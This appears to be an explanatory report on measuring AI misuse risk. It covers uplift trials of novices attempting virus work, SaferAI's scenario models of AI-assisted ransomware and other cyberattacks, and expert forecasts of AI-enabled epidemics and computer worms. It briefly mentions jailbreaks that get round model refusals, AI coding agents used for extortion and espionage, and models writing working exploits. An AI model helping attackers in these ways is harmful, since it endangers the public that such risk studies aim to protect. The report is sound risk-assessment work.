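3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of how much risk the open models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A trial provides evidence for the fourth step. The second, third and fifth steps concern the deployment environment, and a developer has to investigate them separately. In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced marginal risk in the second draft of its guidance on managing misuse.

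The comparison group in a trial can have either the internet alone or an existing model. The internet-only comparison is becoming artificial because ordinary search engines now return AI answers. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their comparison group to use a search tab that excludes AI answers.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows what can go wrong when the comparison group has an existing model. Before publishing the weights of its model Beam, the company gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model from another company, and nobody did any laboratory work. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The mean was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

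Reflection AI took the trial as some evidence that Beam adds no biological risk beyond what open models already pose. The scores are consistent with that, though ten people per group is very few. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot support Reflection AI's other conclusion, that neither model gives novices material help. The participant who scored 56 may have been an unusually able person who would have done as well with a search engine, or the model may have given them the kind of help the trial was meant to detect. That participant should matter more to an assessor than the median, since a single successful attacker can cause a disaster.

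### Are novices the wrong people to test?

One objection to all these trials is that novices are far from able to build a weapon, even with AI, and that models will first make a dangerous difference to people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how the benefit might vary between users. People working alone mainly gain information and remain limited by their practical skills. Organised groups can act on information by sharing skills and equipment, and insiders can get past checks that would stop an outsider. States may gain the least proportionally because they are already capable, but even a small improvement could matter when they have specialists and advanced laboratories to apply it.

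Proportional increases in success rates can mislead. In a hypothetical example, a model that doubles a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% adds one success for every hundred novices who try. If it raises a trained person's chance from 40% to 50%, it adds ten for every hundred trained people who try. Novices could still account for more of the added risk if more than ten times as many of them tried, but a trial cannot measure how many people in either group would try.

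Some evidence covers experienced people, but it comes from written plans. In a 2024 trial by OpenAI, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic reported a larger effect in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). Biologists with doctorate-level training scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although no plan was judged fully workable.

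Both laboratory trials used novices, which is a good reason not to apply their results to anyone else. Testing novices is still useful, because whether AI brings many more people within reach of a weapon is a separate and important question. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the larger trial, writes for METR that trials with expert teams will be much harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer supervision.

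### After the trial ends

Another objection is that an eight-week trial may underestimate what real attackers could eventually do, since they can keep practising, find partners and switch to better models.

More time would probably raise success in both groups, so it could shrink the uplift as well as increase it. At Los Alamos, the AI group's lead fell from two people to one after the second attempt. In the larger trial, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the AI group found the models less helpful at the end than near the beginning. Neither finding suggests that another month would have produced a large difference between the groups. However, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, so many participants had not learned to use everything available to them.

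The results in the table allow a rough estimate of how much teamwork could help. In a team of four, only one person has to succeed at each core task. If the tasks and the people were independent, about 27% of teams with AI would have, for every core task, at least one member who could do it, compared with about 21% of teams without AI. Independence is a crude assumption, because people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at another. Even so, teamwork seems to make much more difference than the mid-2025 models did, and it changes which group is ahead. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that a trial of people working alone suits a threat model with a lone attacker, but not one with an organised group.

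The point about better models is the strongest of the three. Four new frontier models came out while the larger trial was running, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. Forecasters who had seen the results told Parry and colleagues they expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models. The transcript analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues gives a reason to expect a higher rate, since newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held people back.

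In the same post for METR, Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers apply to every model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, and adding another model for the participants to use would be cheap. This schedule assumes that a developer can still tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights.

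### What a trial holds fixed and what it never observes

Researchers running a trial fix much of its environment, including the participants' experience, the time, the equipment, the comparison tools and the safeguards. In Active Site's trial, every participant had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, so the result applies to people who already have both. Hong and colleagues warn that the result does not show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or carry the separate steps through as one project. The trial conditions would be closer to reality in a country where suppliers do not check their customers than in one where careful checks might stop many would-be attackers before the first task.

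Researchers could vary some of these conditions instead of fixing them, for example by running the same trial with good and poor equipment, with safeguards on and off, or with people working alone and in teams. However, each added comparison needs more participants, and 153 participants were already too few for a single comparison.

Trials leave out other conditions entirely. The participants are paid volunteers doing harmless work, so their behaviour cannot show how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would try, or whether access to a model would encourage them. They also don't have to evade the police. The trial ends when a sample passes or fails, so it doesn't test whether an attacker could release a pathogen, or how well hospitals would detect an outbreak and treat the victims. A trial therefore informs only one of the four factors in expected harm, the probability of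 success, and only the part of it that comes before the attack meets any defences.

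## Scenario models that turn test scores into expected harm

A scenario model covers all four factors in expected harm for one kind of attack. Analysts start with an AI model's test scores, estimate how a model with those scores would change each factor, and multiply the factors to get a range of yearly losses. A regulator can compare that range with a limit on acceptable harm, which is impossible with a test score alone.

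The approach comes from nuclear engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke reactor accidents into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that this works when analysts can list the ways a system might fail, and that nobody has such a list for general-purpose AI. SaferAI, a research organisation, therefore models a small number of specific scenarios. Murray and colleagues set out its six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

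### Choosing a scenario and splitting it into factors

The first step is to choose the scenarios. SaferAI defines each one by its attacker, target and method of attack. It classifies attackers on a RAND scale that runs from amateurs to the top units of leading states. With four cybersecurity experts, the researchers dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and favoured attacks that were already common. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to noticeably help attackers.

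One of the nine is a ransomware attack on a small enterprise with 75 to 250 employees, yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million, and reasonable basic security. The attackers are a group of about ten people with about $1 million, who rent their ransomware from a larger criminal operation. They get in through a flaw in the company's internet-facing software, copy its data and lock its files.

In the second step, the researchers split the scenario into the four factors, counting each criminal group as one actor. They divide the chance of success further into stages of the attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. A stage goes into the model only if failing at it would stop the whole attack. The ransomware scenario has eleven stages, and the researchers assume attackers always complete the first two, which are preparation.

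### Estimating the harm without AI

The third step is to estimate each factor for attackers who get little or no benefit from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives these figures for the ransomware scenario, where the low and high values mark a 90% range:

| Factor | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups carrying out this attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
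| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack, averaged over victims who pay and victims who don't | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

None of the best estimates for the stages is below 50%, but their product, the overall chance of success, is only 6.4%. The expected harm is then:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × about $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

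The data behind these figures are thin because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often conceal attacks. To arrive at ten groups, the researchers assumed that about 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware, and that 200 of them are groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those 200 attack companies like this one, that 40% of that subset both steal and lock data, and that 29% of the groups that do both get in through software flaws. The total ranges from about $10 million with the low estimate of one group to about $410 million with the high estimate of 40.

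The researchers made a rough check. Their figures imply that these ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If everyone who rents ransomware earned as much per person, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, compared with the $813 million recorded for 2024. The two totals are fairly close, but the check covers only ransoms, and recovery costs make up about 80% of the damage.

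The same model can show how much the environment matters. The best estimate of the chance of getting into the company's network is 60%, and the high estimate is 90%. If companies in a country patched so slowly that the high estimate applied, expected harm would be about $153 million a year, even with no change in what AI can do.

### From test scores to the factors

The fourth step is to choose indicators, measurements that might show how much a model would change each factor. SaferAI reviewed more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag exercises, each with a record of how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and used the hardest task a model can reliably solve as a measure of its ability.

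The benchmarks are often only loosely related to their factors. BountyBench is the indicator for the number of groups, on the assumption that more groups will attempt an attack if AI makes the early stages easier. Cybench is the indicator for the size of the ransom because some of its tasks involve cryptography, although the researchers concede that ransoms may have little to do with either benchmark. They found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information).

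In the fifth step, experts estimate what a given score would mean for attackers. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. A typical question was how likely the group would be to complete a certain stage if it had a model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. Each expert had 50 estimates to make, one for each of ten factors at each of five difficulty levels.

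The experts raised facts about how criminals operate that no benchmark contains. Some doubted that AI would add many groups, because the hardest part of getting started is being accepted by a ransomware operation, one of which required a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work without such a partner, particularly where the rule of law is weak. Experts also disagreed about how many attacks groups would attempt, since AI could save a lot of technical work but groups might consider more attacks too risky.

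Collecting estimates this way takes weeks or months, so SaferAI used human experts only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, it prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. It did the same for the ransomware scenario as a comparison. One human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

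### Combining the estimates

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, or repeated random sampling. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get one possible yearly loss. After many repetitions, the spread of losses shows how uncertain the experts are. Drawing every factor from the same expert preserves differences in outlook, since an expert who expects AI to help a lot at one stage may well expect it to help at others.

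The table shows the results for the ransomware scenario from 100,000 samples of the simulated experts' estimates. "Late-2025 AI" can solve tasks about as hard as those the best systems could solve at the time. "Benchmark-saturating AI" can solve even the hardest tasks the experts considered.

| | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm, late-2025 AI | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
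| Yearly harm, benchmark-saturating AI | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

With late-2025 AI, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the second row is probably the better guide to current models. That row is also the limit of what the method can estimate with these benchmarks, because two models that can both solve the hardest task get the same estimate even if one is much more capable.

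The $103 million in the table and the $102 million from the earlier calculation are different kinds of estimate, so their closeness doesn't show that AI adds almost nothing. The earlier figure is a product of best estimates, while the one in the table is the peak of a lopsided distribution, in which a few enormous losses pull the average far above the peak. The same mismatch affects the chance of success, whose distribution with late-2025 AI peaks at 1.6%, well below the earlier 6.4%, even though the simulated experts' most likely values were higher than the baseline for seven of the nine uncertain stages. SaferAI avoids this problem by dividing the average loss with AI by the average loss without it.

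### Results for the nine scenarios

By that measure, late-2025 AI increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios:

| Attacker | Attack | Expected harm with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur working alone | Phishing and invoice fraud | Higher (largest increase) |
| One to three people | Data theft using purchased passwords | Higher |
| One to three people | Stealing access to sell to other criminals | Higher |
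| Group of about ten | Overloading a company's online services | Higher |
| Group of about ten | Ransomware, small enterprise | Higher |
| Group of about ten | Ransomware, large enterprise | Lower |
| Highly capable institution | Sabotage of a smaller power utility | Higher |
| Highly capable institution | Sabotage of a larger power utility | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a defence contractor | Lower |

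The increases in seven of the nine scenarios are weaker evidence than they seem, because SaferAI chose scenarios in which it expected AI to help. Comparing the scenarios is more informative. No single factor explains the increases, and AI does not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. In the ransomware scenarios, AI substantially increased the number of successful attacks on small enterprises but made only a modest difference for large ones, which have better defences.

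The method may have caused part of the two decreases. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same. SaferAI's formula for averaging a quantity is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. A range from 1 to 40 with a best guess of 10 has an average of 13.5, while a range from 8 to 12 with the same best guess has an average of 10. If the averages of all four factors fell by that much, expected harm would fall by about 70%, even if no one had concluded that AI makes attackers less effective. The same effect could hide some of the increase in the other scenarios.

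The estimate for espionage also fits poorly with a case that Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. A capable group evidently found the tools worth using, though this does not prove that the campaign succeeded more often than it would have without AI. In another case from 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. SaferAI's scenarios assign such work to small groups or experienced professionals, so AI may be changing who belongs in each category as well as how well they perform.

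The ransomware scenario is the only one where we can compare simulated experts with human ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but that the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if two quantities are each 70% lower, the total is 91% lower, or about one eleventh of the human estimate. The human experts predicted much larger increases in harm, by more than a factor of ten in some comparisons.

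The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. The human estimates could also be too high, since nobody knows the true values. Using an AI model as the expert also creates a problem that the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues calls circularity, because the model making the estimates is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. Here, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates, and its Cybench score also helped define the late-2025 AI being assessed.

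### Treating defences as variables

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes a different use for probability models, deciding when an AI model has crossed a risk threshold. Its main tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable is a point and arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values.

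The invented success rates from the two countries can serve as a small network. Whether an attack on a hospital succeeds depends on whether the attacker has AI and whether the hospital patches its software promptly:

| | Hospital patches promptly | Hospital does not |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without AI | 1% | 4% |
| Attacker with AI | 2% | 8% |

If 70% of hospitals patch promptly, attackers with AI succeed 3.8% of the time (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 8%). If a government campaign raises the share to 90%, they succeed 2.6% of the time. A regulator with a threshold of 3% would find the same AI model above the threshold before the campaign and below it afterwards. The network can also be used to infer conditions from outcomes. If 70% of hospitals patch promptly and we know only that an attacker with AI succeeded, there is a 63% chance that the hospital had not patched promptly. Analysts can use such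 inferences to update the network as incidents come in.

SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, with arrows running from benchmark scores to the factors, but they treat the target's defences as part of the scenario's fixed description. Jackson and colleagues give defences and safeguards their own variables, so an analyst can change them and recalculate. Their example is phishing, where AI can help attackers write and personalise messages but can also help defenders. The added variables give experts more probabilities to estimate. A variable with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

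A standard Bayesian network cannot represent feedback, because its arrows may never form a loop. Suppose that successful attacks lead hospitals to patch faster, and faster patching makes attacks less successful. Each variable is calculated from its causes, so analysts would need to know each of the two rates before they could calculate the other. They can get around this by making a separate copy of each variable for each month, so that January's attacks affect February's patching, which affects February's attacks. But they must then estimate how strongly each month affects the next, and there is little data for that.

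### When one factor changes another

SaferAI's method only partly accounts for factors that depend on each other. Experts estimate the chance of completing each stage assuming the attackers completed the one before, so the stages are not treated as independent. But the number of groups in the model does not change with how often attacks succeed.

If AI doubles the chance of success in the ransomware scenario, expected harm rises from about $102 million to about $205 million. Each group then earns about twice as much from the same number of attempts, which may attract more groups. If the number of groups doubles from 10 to 20, expected harm reaches about $410 million, four times the original figure. An analyst who held the number of groups constant would predict only a twofold increase.

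Factors can also move together because they share a cause. Suppose experts think AI is equally likely to triple the chance of success or leave it unchanged, and they think the same about the number of groups. If the two factors are independent, harm rises fourfold on average (2 × 2), with a 25% chance of a ninefold rise. But a model that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. If both factors triple or neither does, the average rise is fivefold and the chance of a ninefold rise is 50%. Treating the factors as independent would therefore understate the average rise, and would understate the chance of a ninefold rise even more. Estimating the links between factors takes a lot of work, however, because five factors have ten possible pairs and ten factors have 45.

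Assuming constant defences, by contrast, can make the estimate too high. Companies that lose money to ransomware may patch faster and keep better backups, and they can use AI to find their own flaws. If this halved the success rate again, the $410 million would fall back to about $205 million. SaferAI left such responses out of its first models because it reasoned that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That is plausible for a small company over a few months, but less so for a whole economy over several years. Since the other simplification can make the estimate too low, we cannot tell whether the total is too high or too low.

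The models also assume that attackers can use all of the AI's abilities, as if it had no safeguards. The researchers suggest that later versions could multiply the harm by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. Surveys that compare release policies instead ask forecasters directly how safeguards affect harm.

### Should experts estimate the total directly?

Some critics would skip the four factors and ask experts directly how much damage a model will do in a year, given what is known about it. The experts could then consider anything that might matter, including profits that attract more criminals, defenders who respond, governments that intervene and attacks that nobody has thought to model. If a four-factor estimate leaves out something that would change the total tenfold, estimating those factors well will not correct the error.

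The critics are also wary of the agreement that narrow questions tend to produce. If experts agree about every stage of an attack but disagree about the total harm, they must disagree about how to combine the stages. An analyst who chooses one way of combining them hides that disagreement.

SaferAI's researchers reply that narrow questions help ensure that experts are all answering the same question. Experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, and anyone asked to estimate total harm directly would have to imagine a whole scenario that nobody else could inspect. The researchers cite older studies in which people made better estimates by breaking a quantity into parts, though they accept that this may not hold for AI. Splitting harm into factors also shows where it comes from, which helps defenders decide what to fix first. The researchers concede that they could lose these gains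 when they combine the estimates, and they would like to collect direct estimates of total harm as well, to check the detailed ones.

The ransomware study gives some support both to estimating harm factor by factor and to asking experts for the total directly. The nine experts disagreed much more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities. Total damage is also open-ended, so direct estimates would probably vary at least as widely. But the experts' remarks about deposits and the risks of attacking too often suggest that they know a lot about criminals that benchmark scores don't capture, and a direct question would give them more freedom to use that knowledge. A developer deciding whether to release an AI model needs the total, while a company choosing between better backups and faster patching needs the factors. If the two methods gave very different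 totals for the same scenario, the experts could explain what they thought the scenario model had left out.

### How to tell whether a risk model is right

Nobody can check a model of an AI-enabled catastrophe against past cases, the way an insurer checks a flood model against records of past floods, because no such catastrophe has happened and the models are meant to help prevent one. In a workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, 22 experts proposed some partial tests but did not settle what evidence would justify relying on a model that can't be checked this way.

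Sensitivity analysis means changing an input to see how much the result moves. In the ransomware scenario, going from the low to the high estimate for the number of groups multiplies the harm by 40. Doing the same for the ransom multiplies it by only 1.5, because most of the damage is recovery cost. Better data on the number of groups would therefore improve the estimate far more than better data on ransoms. Sensitivity analysis cannot detect a missing factor, though, so a model that omits one can give stable results that are wrong.

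Another proposal is to build several models and compare them. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly loss but both show backups reducing it more than staff training does, and a government choosing what to fund may need only that ranking. A shared ranking is most convincing when the models rest on different assumptions. If they all hold defences constant, their results could all be wrong in the same way.

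How good a scenario model needs to be also depends on its use. Any set of scenarios leaves out some attacks, so workshop participants thought that many current models in effect give a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound can show that harm is above a regulator's limit, but not that it is below. SaferAI considers its own figures useful for setting priorities but advises against using them for decisions without further validation.

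Predictions about ransomware are easier to test than predictions about pandemics because ransomware attacks happen every year. Murray and colleagues see this as an advantage of using numbers. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and recorded losses hardly change, analysts know they have something to fix. But the records are poor, since estimates of damage differ widely between sources and databases of software flaws typically do not record whether AI played a part. It is also getting harder to observe the baseline of what criminals could do without AI as more of them use it, so researchers may have to recruit people for uplift studies to measure it.

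## Forecasts conditional on capabilities and safeguards

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely a harm is if something else is true. Researchers ask a group of people for the chance of a harm, such as a major epidemic in a given year, and then ask the same people for the chance under several combinations of AI capabilities and safeguards. Because the same people answer each time, the differences between their answers show how much they think each condition matters. Forecasters usually estimate the total harm directly, while scenario models build it up factor by factor.

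### Observed and imposed conditions

Suppose a forecaster is asked how likely an epidemic is if governments require companies that make DNA to check their customers. The forecaster might imagine *observing* that this law has passed and ask what else is likely to be true of that world, or imagine *imposing* the law while leaving everything else alone and ask what it would change.

These two readings can give opposite answers. In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that terrorists become seriously interested in biological weapons. Without the law, the yearly risk of an epidemic is 2% if they do and 0.5% if they don't. The law halves the risk in both cases, but governments pass it 90% of the time when terrorists are interested and 10% when they are not.

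| Yearly risk of an epidemic | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Condition observed | 0.77% | 0.54% |
| Condition imposed | 0.4% | 0.8% |

A forecaster who learns that governments have passed the law should infer a 69% chance that terrorists are interested, and so should forecast a higher risk than if there were no law. A government deciding whether to pass the law should use the bottom row.

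A forecast conditional on a capability or safeguard can treat it as observed, which makes it evidence about other conditions, or as imposed. If a trial shows that a model can coach novices through virology, the model is probably good at other parts of an attack too, and competitors' models are probably nearly as capable. A developer that has just seen this result should account for these implications, so it needs a forecast that treats the capability as observed. But the developer chooses its own safeguards, so it needs a forecast that treats them as imposed. Unless researchers specify which they mean, respondents may interpret the same question differently.

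### The biological-risk survey

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The researchers asked for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI achieved various test results in early 2026, and if various safeguards were in place.

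| Condition | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same capability, with model safeguards and DNA-order screening | 0.4% |

The capability raises the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.25%, and the safeguards lower it to 0.4%, removing about 89% of the increase. Since an epidemic of this size kills at least 100,000 people, the minimum expected toll is 300 deaths a year without the capability, 1,250 with it, and 400 with both the capability and the safeguards.

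The 0.4% depends on two sets of measures being in place together. The first is that the most capable models stay proprietary, so nobody can download their weights, and are protected against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's refusals. The second is that major economies require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A developer can protect its own model, but it can't pass a law or stop competitors from publishing weights. The 89% is a forecast of what companies and governments could achieve together, so a developer acting alone should expect less.

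The calculation also uses group medians. The expert in the middle of the group on one question may not be in the middle on the next, so the 89% need not match what any individual expert believed.

Individual forecasts of such rare events vary widely. When Parry and colleagues later asked 77 other forecasters and experts a similar question, the median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The capability in the earlier survey raised the median about fourfold. That ratio is probably more useful than the percentages, because people who disagree this much about the baseline could still agree on how much AI multiplies it.

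### From a trial result to expected deaths

An uplift study measures a success rate, but a government wants to know how many deaths that rate implies. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates this for attackers who work alone or in very small groups and try to start an epidemic. The estimate is conditional on a controlled trial finding that AI increases by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus, and on a panel of judges rating attack plans made with AI as satisfactory.

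Righetti's model covers three groups of people. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is the estimate with AI.

| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.1%, 1% |
| Share of those who get past other obstacles, such as the police | 67% | 26% | 26% |
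| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.02 |

Righetti's tables label the third row as the share of people who would be stopped, but the rest of the report treats it as a success rate, which fits the totals better.

To get the yearly risk, we multiply down each column, add the three results, and multiply the total by the 20% chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. This gives about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. Righetti's simulations, which allow for uncertainty in the inputs, give 0.15% and 1.05%. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, before any new safeguards.

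The trial would supply only one of the changes in the table, the rise from 1% to 11% among science graduates. Righetti infers the others. An AI model that helps graduates this much would probably help trained biologists too, so Righetti doubles their success rate. This treats the trial result as evidence of what else the model can do. Righetti also assumes that people are more likely to try something if they think it will work, and doubles the number who would try in the two larger groups. Without that assumption, the risk with AI would be about 0.7%. A little under half of the added risk therefore comes from an assumption about motives, which no laboratory trial can test.

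In the model, AI also changes who poses most of the risk, from trained biologists (about three quarters without AI) to science graduates (about 60% with AI). Background checks on laboratory staff would then cover much less of the risk.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own risk estimates. The median rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had read a draft explaining Righetti's reasoning and may have anchored on it. The larger survey avoided this problem because its respondents saw no estimates from the researchers. However, Righetti co-wrote that survey and recruited the five superforecasters from among its respondents, so the two studies are not independent.

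Active Site's trial found no such gain with mid-2025 models, though it used a harmless virus.

### The computer-worm study

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. In 2017, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya locked or destroyed data around the world, causing about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimated how much more damage to expect if AI made such worms easier to build. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published it in July 2026.

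The main obstacle to building such a worm is obtaining what the study calls an *elite exploit*, an attack tool that works on widely used software, spreads without the victim doing anything, and gives the attacker extensive control of the machine. The US National Security Agency had developed the exploits behind both worms. Somebody leaked them in April 2017, and both attacks followed within about two months. The leak was almost like an experiment, because it suddenly gave other attackers the tools while little else changed. It is therefore good evidence that a lack of exploits had been holding them back.

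In Halstead and Righetti's capability condition, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits. Each hacker works alone, full time, for three months. Unless told otherwise in a question, respondents were to assume that developers publish the model's weights with no safeguards.

The first wave of the survey, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, of whom 13 were superforecasters and eight were experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, including only four experts. The researchers recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had commented on drafts of the study. The results below come from the first wave:

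| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, without further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same chance, with the capability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms in 2026, without further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage, with the capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

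Halstead and Righetti find the baseline damage implausible. There have been only two major worms of this type since 2009, which suggests average damage of about $1 billion a year, so the respondents' baselines look at least ten times too high. If the respondents overstated the damage with AI by the same factor, the added damage would fall from $52 billion to about $5 billion for the median expert, and from $23 billion to about $2 billion for the median superforecaster. Both corrected figures are within the range of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year that AI adds in the researchers' separate model, which multiplies attackers' capability, their willingness and the damage from the first major worm. The ratio of damage with AI to baseline damage would stay the same after the correction, at about 4.5 for the expert and 3.3 for the superforecaster.

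Some respondents treated the capability as a sign of wider changes. They noted that if lone hackers could develop elite exploits, criminal groups and states might have become more capable too. The 41% may therefore include much more than the effect of helping lone hackers.

### Restricted access and a head start for defenders

The researchers also asked how two other release policies would change the risk, assuming AI has the capability. Under the first, restricted access, people can use the models only through the developers' servers, and the models refuse to find flaws or write exploits. Under the second, the public gets the same restricted version for four months, while four large software companies and three groups of vetted security testers get an unrestricted one. The developer then publishes the weights without safeguards.

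The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected each policy to reduce the chance of a $10 billion worm. Individual respondents disagreed widely about the size of the reduction, and some expected it to be small.

Respondents thought that restricted access would mostly stop less skilled attackers, because more sophisticated groups could get around the safeguards or steal the weights. The question also made the demanding assumption that no open model would be meaningfully better than the best one available in August 2024. In an appendix, Halstead and Righetti put open models only about six months behind the leading ones. The answers therefore apply to a world where all open models stay near the August 2024 level, and probably overstate what one company could achieve by restricting access to its own models.

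Many respondents doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders, who may have a great many flaws to fix. Software companies took an average of 52 days to fix the serious flaws that a Google security team reported in 2021. At that pace, about 68 of the 120 days would be left for finding the flaws and for users to install the fixes. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of fixes for widely used software now reach users within two weeks to three months. The head start could protect most users if this took two weeks, but if it took three months, many would still be exposed when the weights came out, even if defenders had found every flaw on the first day.

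AI may shorten the 52 days by writing fixes faster, but it has less influence over when hospitals install them. In data from 2008–2014, half of users took around 100 days to install a fix. A country whose hospitals are still that slow would get little protection from a head start that works well elsewhere.

### Capabilities that arrived years early

One condition in the biological survey was that AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic under that condition at 1.5%, five times the baseline. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

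The worm forecasts also look too late. Halstead and Righetti's summary gives the median forecast for the capability as 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters, while a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. But models became much better at developing exploits in early 2026. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti now consider the survey's dates conservative, and cannot rule out that a model like Mythos would meet their condition if someone published its weights without safeguards. OpenAI's tests of Astra, which broke through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, also suggest that the dates are too late.

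Forecasters made the opposite mistake about Active Site's trial, overestimating how well novices with AI would do. Virologists were furthest off, with a median prediction that 40% would succeed. The superforecasters' median was 16%, and the actual rate was 5.2%. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence about who forecasts best, but it does show that people who know the laboratory work well can still misjudge how novices will do at it.

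### Do wrong dates undermine the conditional estimates?

In principle, forecasters can be wrong about when AI will gain a capability and still be right about what would follow if it did. The researchers also fixed the dates in their questions, so respondents did not have to rely on their own timelines.

However, people's timelines influence how they interpret a condition. Someone who expects AI to pass a virology test in the 2030s may picture a far more advanced system that could also guide a novice through the practical work. The model that passed was o3, and novices in Active Site's trial who could use o3 and other leading models did no better on the main outcome than novices without them. The 1.5% forecast may therefore apply more to the AI that experts imagined than to the AI that passed the test.

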